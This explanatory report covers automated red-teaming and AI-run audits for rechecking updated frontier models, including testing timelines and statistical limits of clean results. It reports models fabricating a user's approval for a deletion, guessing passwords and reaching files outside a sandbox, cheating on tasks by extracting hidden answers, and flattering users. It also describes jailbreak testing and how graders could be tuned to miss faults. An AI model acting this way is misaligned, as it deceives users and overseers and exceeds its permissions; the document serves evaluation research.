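# Automated red-teaming and AI-run evaluation as a way to recheck updated AI models quickly

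## What must be rechecked when an AI model is updated

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and bad conduct before release. The results describe the version tested, but developers keep changing the model afterwards. They train it further, rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools or replace the filters around it. After each change, someone has to decide whether the old safety conclusion still holds. Repeating the whole assessment by hand may take more expert time than the release schedule allows, so developers have given parts of the work to other language models, which write attacks, hold test conversations and score the replies.

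A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and settings. Reverification means repeating enough of a safety assessment after the model changes to say whether the earlier conclusion still holds. Much of this testing is red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming began in US military simulations of the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024).

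### What a safety assessment contains

Developers publish their assessments in documents called system cards. A recent one, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same weights. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users.

Part of the assessment tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. Some of these tests run without people. On two long virology planning tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. In other tests, specialists worked through scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biology experts gave a median rating of 2, which means the model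 saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Because expert ratings can vary this much, they are not a fixed standard for judging automated results.

A second part tests the safeguards against misuse. The usual threat is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two versions of the test. The first replays a fixed set of prompts that attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. In the second, attackers read the target's answers and change their approach over several turns, and the target passes only if it withstands all *n* attempts in the attackers' budget. The fixed set is easy to rerun after an update and tests each model on the same prompts, but it becomes less informative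 over time. OpenAI expected the older models to do worse on it because the prompts were designed against them, and a good score for a new model shows mainly that old attacks have stopped working.

Evaluators must also recheck whether the updated model deceives users, ignores limits or skips a required approval when nobody has asked it to. Anthropic checked Fable 5.1 for such behavior using simulated scenarios, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, a review of training episodes and an examination of the model's internal activity. The monitoring found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user.

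Finally, people have to judge the evidence as a whole. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out the company's long-term aim of producing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly takes this form, with eight numbered claims about misaligned models, a list of limitations and an overall assessment. Scores alone do not determine this judgement. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. It did so even though Mythos 5.1 had done better on the main behavioural audit than its direct predecessor, Mythos 5, though slightly worse than another recent model, Opus 5.

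### What can change after approval

Even a first assessment relies on more than one snapshot of a model. Anthropic's experts mostly worked with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1, which the company considered representative. It had removed that version's training to refuse, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Developers also carry conclusions over from one model to the next. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. For models that do not push the frontier, Anthropic says it may skip costly work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Developers therefore already practise a form of reverification, but it is unsettled how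 much of the old evidence remains valid after a given change.

A change to the weights is the most far-reaching kind of update. A model does not store each behaviour separately, so training meant to change one can also change others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. An average over all topics could have hidden both changes.

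A habit can also spread well beyond the tasks where a model learned it. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that a small fraction of the computer-use exercises opened on a login screen for which the model had no password, and that guessing one earned reward. The company then built a test from environments without this flaw. The model tried to guess credentials in every run, and in about 20% of runs it attempted more serious circumvention. Every production Claude model also guessed, so the test does not show how much this training run contributed to the behaviour. Still, a recheck confined to the faulty exercises would probably have missed the behaviour elsewhere.

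Other changes do not alter the model's weights. The easiest is an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Anthropic's own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so editing a few paragraphs could undo some of that improvement.

Filters can affect a system in unexpected ways. When the filters on Fable 5.1 detect certain risky requests, they pass them to an older model. With the filters on, the system measured slightly less aligned than the model alone, because the older models answered some requests that the new one would have refused (though the older models may be less capable of causing real harm). Developers also change filters soon after release. On June 11, 2026, two days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic revised its description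 of one safeguard because a different mechanism had replaced it, according to the change log in the models' *System Card* (2026).

New tools give a model new ways to fail. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, a partner let the model send code to a compiler outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. Products built later on an approved model raise the same problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and on September 29 added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

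The reasoning budget, meaning how much computation the model may use to think before it answers, also matters. A test at the highest setting does not cover all the lower ones, because a model can do better at a lower setting. For example, Anthropic corrected its card to say that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, at "high" effort and not at "max".

Anthropic and OpenAI mainly test the bare model. Anthropic says its alignment assessment does not focus on differences caused by changes to its apps or external safeguards, and OpenAI runs its main safety and jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production. This makes sense because a finding about the bare model still holds when a filter changes, but it also means a clean result is weaker evidence about the product people use.

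The tests change too, so a different score after an update may reflect the test rather than the model. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It also revised some of GPT-6 Astra's health results after finding a misconfigured evaluation. To separate changes in the model from changes in the test, developers can run the same version of the test on the old and new snapshots, provided they have kept the old one working.

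### One test from beginning to end

The idea of automating such tests dates from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to write half a million questions for a chatbot and a trained classifier to detect offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks from manual red-teaming.

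Current systems have the same basic structure. The model under test is called the target. An attacker or auditor probes it, a grader scores its behavior, and software connects them. Together, these parts form a pipeline that runs with little human work. Suppose a developer has retrained a coding assistant and wants to know whether it still waits for a person's approval before deleting data. An audit like the one Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1 would test this roughly as follows.

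It starts from a seed, a short written instruction that describes the situation to explore. Anthropic has about 2,100 of them, largely handwritten. The auditor, a language-model agent, turns the seed into a scene. It writes the target's system prompt, plays the user, and supplies tools, either by inventing their output or by connecting the target to a real but isolated computer. Here it might play a hurried engineer whose disk is full, and set up a delete command that requires sign-off. If the target behaves well, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another line, so that one session may contain dozens of conversations. It need not play an enemy; many seeds describe routine work. (Petri, Anthropic's openly released auditing tool, works along similar lines.)

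The grader then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, including whether the model bypassed an approval gate. It scores every transcript on nearly every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, and Anthropic treats them as useful mainly for comparing models. That is less of a problem for reverification, because the developer wants to compare two snapshots. The report averages about 4,100 sessions per model and compares the new model with its predecessors, with margins of error.

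An attacker works in a tighter loop. In the version that *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes, the attacker sends a prompt, the target replies, and an evaluator judges the exchange. The attacker then uses the verdict to adapt the prompt and tries again. This loop suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether anyone can extract a forbidden recipe, while an auditor suits the vaguer question of how a model behaves when the situation invites misconduct.

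People still decide which harms matter, write most of the seeds and scoring criteria, carry out the expert exercises in biology and chemistry, and make the final decision on release. They also review transcripts. Anthropic's alignment assessment generated tens of thousands, of which experts read hundreds by hand, and the whole investigation took many person-days. Manual review first exposed the password-guessing problem. Anthropic had already tested its training environments for such loopholes, but with older, weaker models that could not find some of them, and it had not rechecked old environments when its methods improved.

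Red-teaming results from an early version of a model may be obsolete once the developer updates the system. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and describes how a failure found by an outside expert can supply the prompts and criteria for a repeatable, automated evaluation, which the developer can use to monitor later versions.

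### What the evidence has to settle

Whether such a pipeline can replace a repeated assessment depends first on coverage, the share of important failures that a test would find if they were present. In the 2022 experiment, when Perez and colleagues trained their attacker to provoke as many offensive replies as possible, its success rate rose above 40%. But 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, so most of its attempts tested the same weakness. Anthropic lists gaps in its own audit, including very long tasks, groups of models working together and conversations in languages other than English. It adds that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well in any feasible number of sessions, a limit it considers inherent to behavioural testing.

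The testing models may also share errors with the target, making mistakes on the same items and so failing to expose them. In the 2022 experiment, the attacker, the chatbot and the classifier were all versions of one model, Gopher. Four years later, Anthropic used Mythos 5 and a variant of it to audit Mythos 5.1, with Mythos 5 also serving as grader. Using a closely related model is convenient, and a strong model may well test the target better than a weak, unrelated one. But if the tester and the target both learned from similar data that some conduct is acceptable, a clean score may reflect their agreement more than the target's safety.

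The last question is whether a rival state would believe the result. Inside a company, the engineer who reruns a test can check which snapshot is on the server, read the grader's instructions and ask a colleague to review the transcripts. The company has commercial reasons to want a reassuring answer, but a wrong one also harms it. Between states that have agreed to limit dangerous AI, the inspected side may gain from a false pass. That side holds the weights and may also supply developer-built tools (attackers, auditors, graders or test software made by the company whose model is under test). If so, it could tune the attacker to avoid known weaknesses or train the grader to overlook them, and an inspector who saw only the scores could not detect this.

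Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set three conditions for an evaluation that another country could rely on. The tested model must be the model of interest, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the tests must measure what they are supposed to measure. Protecting secrets makes the other two conditions harder to meet. Inspectors want access to the weights, which the developer guards, and they want to keep their test prompts hidden, since a developer who knows the prompts can train the model to pass. Scher and Thiergart think self-reported evaluations provide very little confidence on their own, and wrote that outside testing relied almost entirely on trusting developers not to act adversarially.

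Updates make the first condition harder to keep. An inspector can confirm that two snapshots are identical by comparing hashes, short digital fingerprints computed from the weights and code, provided that the hardware producing them is secure. But any change to the weights breaks the match, and the inspector can't tell from the mismatch whether the model's behavior has changed a little or a lot. Scher and Thiergart observe that developers often modify a model between the version that outside testers see and the version that customers get. They suggest tamper-resistant records that would show whether one model is a lightly altered descendant of another. That would limit the amount of change, though the password-guessing case suggests that a small part of a training mix can have wide effects. They also raise the possibility of an "evaluations bot", a testing system that the two countries would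 build jointly and that each would trust to examine the other's models without leaking secrets. It would have to be competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate, and the two governments would still need to agree on which updates require a developer to submit a model to it again.

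## Records of real evaluations: how long they take and what automation shortens

Since late 2024, outside testers have typically had between a few working days and four weeks with a new frontier model before its release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is a public list of the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Its author compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the result, so its figures are less reliable than those in an evaluator's own report. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a report from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, gives the same figure as the list. The other rows below come from the list.

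| Model | Release | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
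| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | three working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI gave the first figure for o3 and o4-mini and METR gave the second. The two figures match if OpenAI counted working days. Testing times show no steady trend. METR's rose to three weeks for GPT-5 and then fell to two, while the UK institute's fell from eight days to three working days between two Claude models released about ten weeks apart. The testers were looking for different things, and many developers do not disclose how long testing took, so these cases may not be typical.

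Even a long window does not guarantee a good test, because quality also depends on what the testers can see. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of earlier models. For a narrow question, a short window may be enough.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar conduct, received one version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments. Faster software for running tests would not have helped much, because Apollo still had to develop the tests.

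The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a longer norm. As miclchen quotes it, the Code describes at least 20 business days (four calendar weeks) as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close. METR first had access to it exactly four weeks before release, though the evaluation took three. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, also mentions 20 business days, but for "substantially novel systems", which seems to leave room for shorter checks of small updates.

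For models that a developer has already assessed, the EU rules rely on the developer's written report. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under these rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and to revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. These commitments don't specify how many days of testing a revision needs. Six months is also long compared with the time between recent releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

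### Where the days go

METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It received an early version on November 4, 2025 and a second on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was final. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected the second version's results and that it should ideally rerun the evaluations. METR collected all the results in its report after this notice, except those it labels as coming from the early version. It sent OpenAI a draft on November 14.

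METR went from a suspect set of results to a draft report in about two days, though some of the final numbers may have arrived after the draft, since the whole evaluation lasted two weeks. It was this fast because most of the set-up was already done. METR had a suite of 170 software tasks and estimates of how long each takes a person, mostly from contractors who had done the work. It uses these to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Collecting the human times is slow, but METR can reuse them for every new model. Codex-Max's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

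Elicitation, the search for settings and software that bring out a model's full ability, went less smoothly. METR tried OpenAI's own Codex software in place of its usual agent software and estimated a time horizon of less than an hour. For infrastructure reasons it could not run the two on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison was preliminary. An update may change which software suits the model best, so an evaluator who keeps the old set-up for a rerun may underestimate the new model's ability.

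Running the tests takes more machine time than staff time. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, the most it had allowed until then. The 385 runs on its two main sets of tasks could therefore use up to about 12 billion tokens. Tokens beyond the first 5 million per attempt brought only modest gains. A rerun capped at 5 million per attempt would use at most about 2 billion, but it would give a less reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

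Automation saved the most human work in reading the transcripts. METR had a monitor based on GPT-5 search the 385 runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test to score a success. The monitor flagged 27, so people read only 7% of the runs for this check, and they confirmed cheating in 14. The same monitor had caught 95% of cases in an earlier collection of known cheating by other models. Counting the 14 confirmed runs as failures cut the estimated time horizon by about an hour and lowered the top of its range from 10 hours to 6. A second search, for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, produced seven flags, all of them false alarms. The monitor was less reliable at this task, having caught 79% of artificial examples.

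Seven months later, METR (2026) ran the same kind of check on GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, which is far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. For Codex-Max, the same choice had moved the estimate only from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR considered none of the figures for Sol robust, and relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. The runs were automated, but people still had to decide what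 should count as a success, and more testing time would not have settled that question.

Automation hardly shortens some steps. On November 5, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions about how it had trained Codex-Max, including whether training had put pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI answered the most critical ones on November 10. METR's conclusions depended on these answers, which it did not verify. Any update that involves new training reopens these questions, and only people with inside knowledge can answer them. METR also scored two long programming projects by hand, each of which would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, though one attempt made notably more progress than GPT-5 had. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

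Some slow work happens after release. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, at least three weeks after customers got the model. One claim under review was that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from an assessment like Anthropic's. Test scores cannot establish such a claim without a good deal of argument.

### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

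OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, similarly separates fast work from slow work. Scalable evaluations are automated tests that measure a stand-in for a dangerous ability. Each has an indicative threshold, a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Deep dives check the automated results against slower evidence, such as red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies in biology and assessments by outside evaluators. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI made this split because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and the tests had to keep up.

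Every model the policy covers goes through the scalable evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then reads the results and can declare a threshold crossed or not crossed, or order a deep dive. This process saves a great deal of expert time if the automated tests tend to raise false alarms, because the experts can dismiss them. It is riskier if the tests miss things, because the group may recommend no further action when every score is below its threshold, and then no expert looks for what the tests missed.

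The policy also requires testing only for new or updated deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Small updates count if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. According to a footnote, models that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. These rules are somewhat circular, because testing is the main way to discover an unexpected increase. Running a cheap automated test on every update would be a sensible solution, and this is probably the strongest case for automation in this field.

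Much still depends on the company's judgement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check whether it has kept them. An outsider could not easily tell from such a policy whether a particular update required new tests.

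The footnote's exemption no longer covers OpenAI's strongest models. On August 18, 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level above "High". After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra did, as it announced in *Path to Astra*, and it released the model two days later. Models derived from Astra start above the "High" threshold, so they are not exempt. Determining whether Astra met the "Critical" threshold took at least two weeks, even though OpenAI had full access to the model and strong reasons to hurry.

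Results can follow a release fairly quickly when someone maintains a standing set of tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps the items of its 17 benchmarks private and runs new models on them. By December 2, 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had results for GPT-6.2 Astra, dated November 17, and Gemini 4 Neon, dated November 18. Attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts on Astra and 6.2% on Neon. But Gray Swan had published 16 results for Astra and only eight for Neon, so some comparisons were not yet possible.

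Outside testers have less control over their equipment. In July 2026, several of them described their limits in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some had only days to test, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on requests keeps them from finishing large evaluations before release. Bigger tests also use more computing power, which is making good ones too expensive to build. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, traced these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them.

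The testers' other complaint is that many benchmarks no longer distinguish between models. If every model scores 95%, an updated model will probably score 95% again, whether or not the update changed anything important. Replacing such a benchmark can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity test, built on serious unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. A rerun may not be worth doing without new test material, although the new material does not make the rerun faster.

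OpenAI is piloting a different arrangement, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), in which Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce work in a secure environment on its premises. Apollo was unable to prepare its experiments for Opus 4.6. If assessors stay between releases, they could do this preparation before the next model arrives.

### A schedule for one rerun

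These records allow a rough estimate of how long a rerun would take. Suppose a developer has retrained a coding assistant, already has a working pipeline and has kept the old snapshot. The developer wants to compare the two snapshots using an audit the size of Anthropic's, about 4,100 sessions per model.

| Working day | Work | Published figures | Assumed figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the new snapshot, start up the old one, try a small batch | none | one day |
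| 2–3 | Run the audit on both snapshots, with the fixed test sets alongside | 4,100 sessions per model | one hour per session, 200 sessions at once |
| 4–6 | Read the transcripts that a monitor flags | 7% flagged, as in METR's search for cheating | 15 minutes per transcript, six readers |
| 7 | Repeat tests that broke or gave unclear results | none (METR took about two days to reach a draft after its bug notice) | one day |
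| 8 | Write up the results and decide | none | one day |

The 8,200 sessions take 41 hours to run, day and night. Reading the 574 sessions that the monitor flags takes longer, about 144 hours, or three days for six people. The rerun thus takes eight working days, well under the Code's 20.

The estimate depends most on how many sessions can run at once and what share the monitor flags. An outside tester limited to 20 simultaneous sessions would need 410 hours, or about 17 days, just to run them. METR's 7% comes from a search for one kind of fault in software tasks, so the share could be quite different here. If the monitor flagged 1%, six people could read everything it flagged in half a day, and the rerun would take six days. A lower rate is an improvement only if the monitor is not missing more problems.

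The schedule leaves out the steps that are hardest to shorten: expert trials in biology or chemistry, questions to the people who did the training, and inventing a test for a behaviour nobody has looked for before. That may be acceptable for a routine update to a coding assistant, but for a model close to a dangerous threshold, the missing work could easily take longer than the eight days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

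OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can go wrong when the tests are fast and the results look good. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks and the decision to release.

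The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A developer that rechecks each change separately can miss this kind of failure, so a rerun has to test the finished model.

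Before release, the model went through automated tests on fixed datasets, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Users in the trial seemed to like the new version, which is unsurprising in hindsight because it flattered them. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

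Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The case shows that people can sense a fault before anyone has written a test for it. One case does not show how often such impressions are right, and the post-mortem gives no count of updates that felt odd to testers but turned out to be harmless.

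OpenAI began rolling out the model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The time from first release to full withdrawal was about five days, less than the schedule above allows for a rerun. Returning to the old version needed little new testing because OpenAI already knew how that version behaved in use. The emergency edit to the system prompt was a small but untried change to a live product.

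Withdrawing an update quickly works for faults that show up in ordinary use within days and do limited damage before then. It would be a poor substitute for testing if the update had made the model better at helping someone build a weapon, since a single user might cause harm that nobody could undo.

Afterwards OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when quantitative results are good. Others now routinely test for sycophancy too, and Gray Swan's tracker includes a benchmark for it. Faults that have not yet been identified are harder to plan for. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, OpenAI presents its fixed tests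 as a way to measure known risks and relies on monitoring and adversarial auditing for much of the rest.

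## Statistical theory: what a clean automated rerun can prove

Suppose the eight-day rerun of the coding assistant ends without a single failure. That result limits how often the updated model can be failing on tests like these, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe. How tight the limit is depends on how many tests there were, how much they repeated one another, and how closely they resembled what users will do.

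### No failures in n trials

If a model fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on p. For example, after 3,000 tests with no failures, the model could still fail about once in 1,000 tests.

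*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies such a rate by the expected number of requests to estimate how many failures would occur in use. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 requests and handles a million a day would fail 1,000 times a day, yet it would still have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million clean runs. With 200 one-hour sessions running at a time, as in the schedule above, those runs would take 625 days.

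The bound is only an upper limit, so the true rate may well be zero. It assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet, which is rarely true of an audit built to provoke misconduct. It also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Long tasks need another assumption. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task into stages and start the agent at each one from a prepared position, because complete successes are too rare to count. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what these stage tests can show about the whole task. Suppose there are four stages, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts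 is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was from the prepared position, whatever it has learned on the way, and the audit does not test this assumption.

### Many runs from few seeds

A pipeline can easily reach 3,000 runs by starting many of them from the same seed, but those runs are not independent. If the model asks for approval in the first ten versions of the full-disk scenario, it will probably ask in the eleventh. The intra-seed correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 when runs from one seed are no more alike than runs from different seeds, and 1 when all runs from the same seed give the same result.

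The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per seed and ρ is the correlation between runs from the same seed. With 100 seeds, 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 9.7, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 310 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

Adding runs per seed barely improves this. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that one item can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent observations, however often a model repeats it. Here that limit is 3.3 per seed. Suppose the fault appears in only a few kinds of situation, and the model fails 30% of the time in those. Thirty runs will almost certainly expose the fault in a seed of this kind, and another thirty would add almost nothing, so detection depends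 on whether the set contains such a seed. Even if a hundred seeds come back clean, about 3% of situations could still be of this kind, which would make the overall failure rate 0.9%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that the correction is only a first approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which every seed has its own failure rate and these rates follow a smooth curve. With the same figures, that model gives a bound of about 0.45%. The right bound therefore depends on how failures cluster. A record without failures can't show this, so the developer has to take the correlation from earlier versions that did fail.

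Published correlations suggest that 0.3 is not extreme. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt, which made 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* found that when language models rated the same item ten times on one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem when several questions share a passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for this tripled the margin of error on one reading test, which is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions.

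Writing more seeds is therefore better than rerunning the old ones. Anthropic's audit ran about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 seeds, an average of two per seed. At a correlation of 0.3, these sessions would still be worth about 3,200 independent trials. But people write most of those seeds, so the step that improves the statistics most is also one of the least automated. A language model could write more, though seeds that reword the same idea would add little.

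### Old and new snapshots on the same tests

Replaying the same tests on the approved snapshot and the new one answers a narrower question, which is whether the model has become worse. Rare failures still require large samples. Suppose the old snapshot fails 1% of the tests and the new one 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the developer needs about 2,300 independent runs per version:

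n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% levels. The second bracket is the random variation in the two results, and the divisor is the square of the difference to be detected. Halving that difference would roughly quadruple the number of runs.

Comparing the versions test by test (pairing), as Miller recommends, takes fewer tests than comparing their averages, because some tests are hard for both versions and subtraction removes this shared difficulty. If the two versions' results on the same test have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,200 tests are enough, each run on both versions. In the best case, where the new version fails every test the old one failed and an equal number of others, about 780 are enough. Pairing doesn't help if the results are uncorrelated, and it will probably help least after a large update,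 when the developer has most reason to worry.

A simple way to find tests worth checking is to count how often the two versions choose a different outcome, such as answering instead of refusing. *RADE* (2026) proposes this measure and notes that it misses changes in an answer's content when both versions answer. The count will also rarely be zero, even for an unchanged model. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict over 20 replies only 92.5% of the time. A developer who replays each test once will therefore see many apparent changes that are noise.

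Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this noise by sampling every model version twice and comparing it with itself. With 30 questions, each asked in six wordings but counted once, the smallest shift the method could detect was about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always behaved well, and 6.5 to 11 points in models that varied more. Kaplan also argues that a grader's mistakes mostly cancel if it makes the same ones on both versions, unless the grader can't detect any of the change.

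His main result is that a model's settings can hide a change in its behavior. He trained Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful, and then asked it about chances to gain resources or influence beyond what its task required. With reasoning switched on, which is the default, it gave the good answer about as often as a version trained only on correct advice, so it would have passed a replay at that setting. With reasoning off, it gave the good answer 30 percentage points less often. The contamination was deliberate and very heavy, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause such a change.

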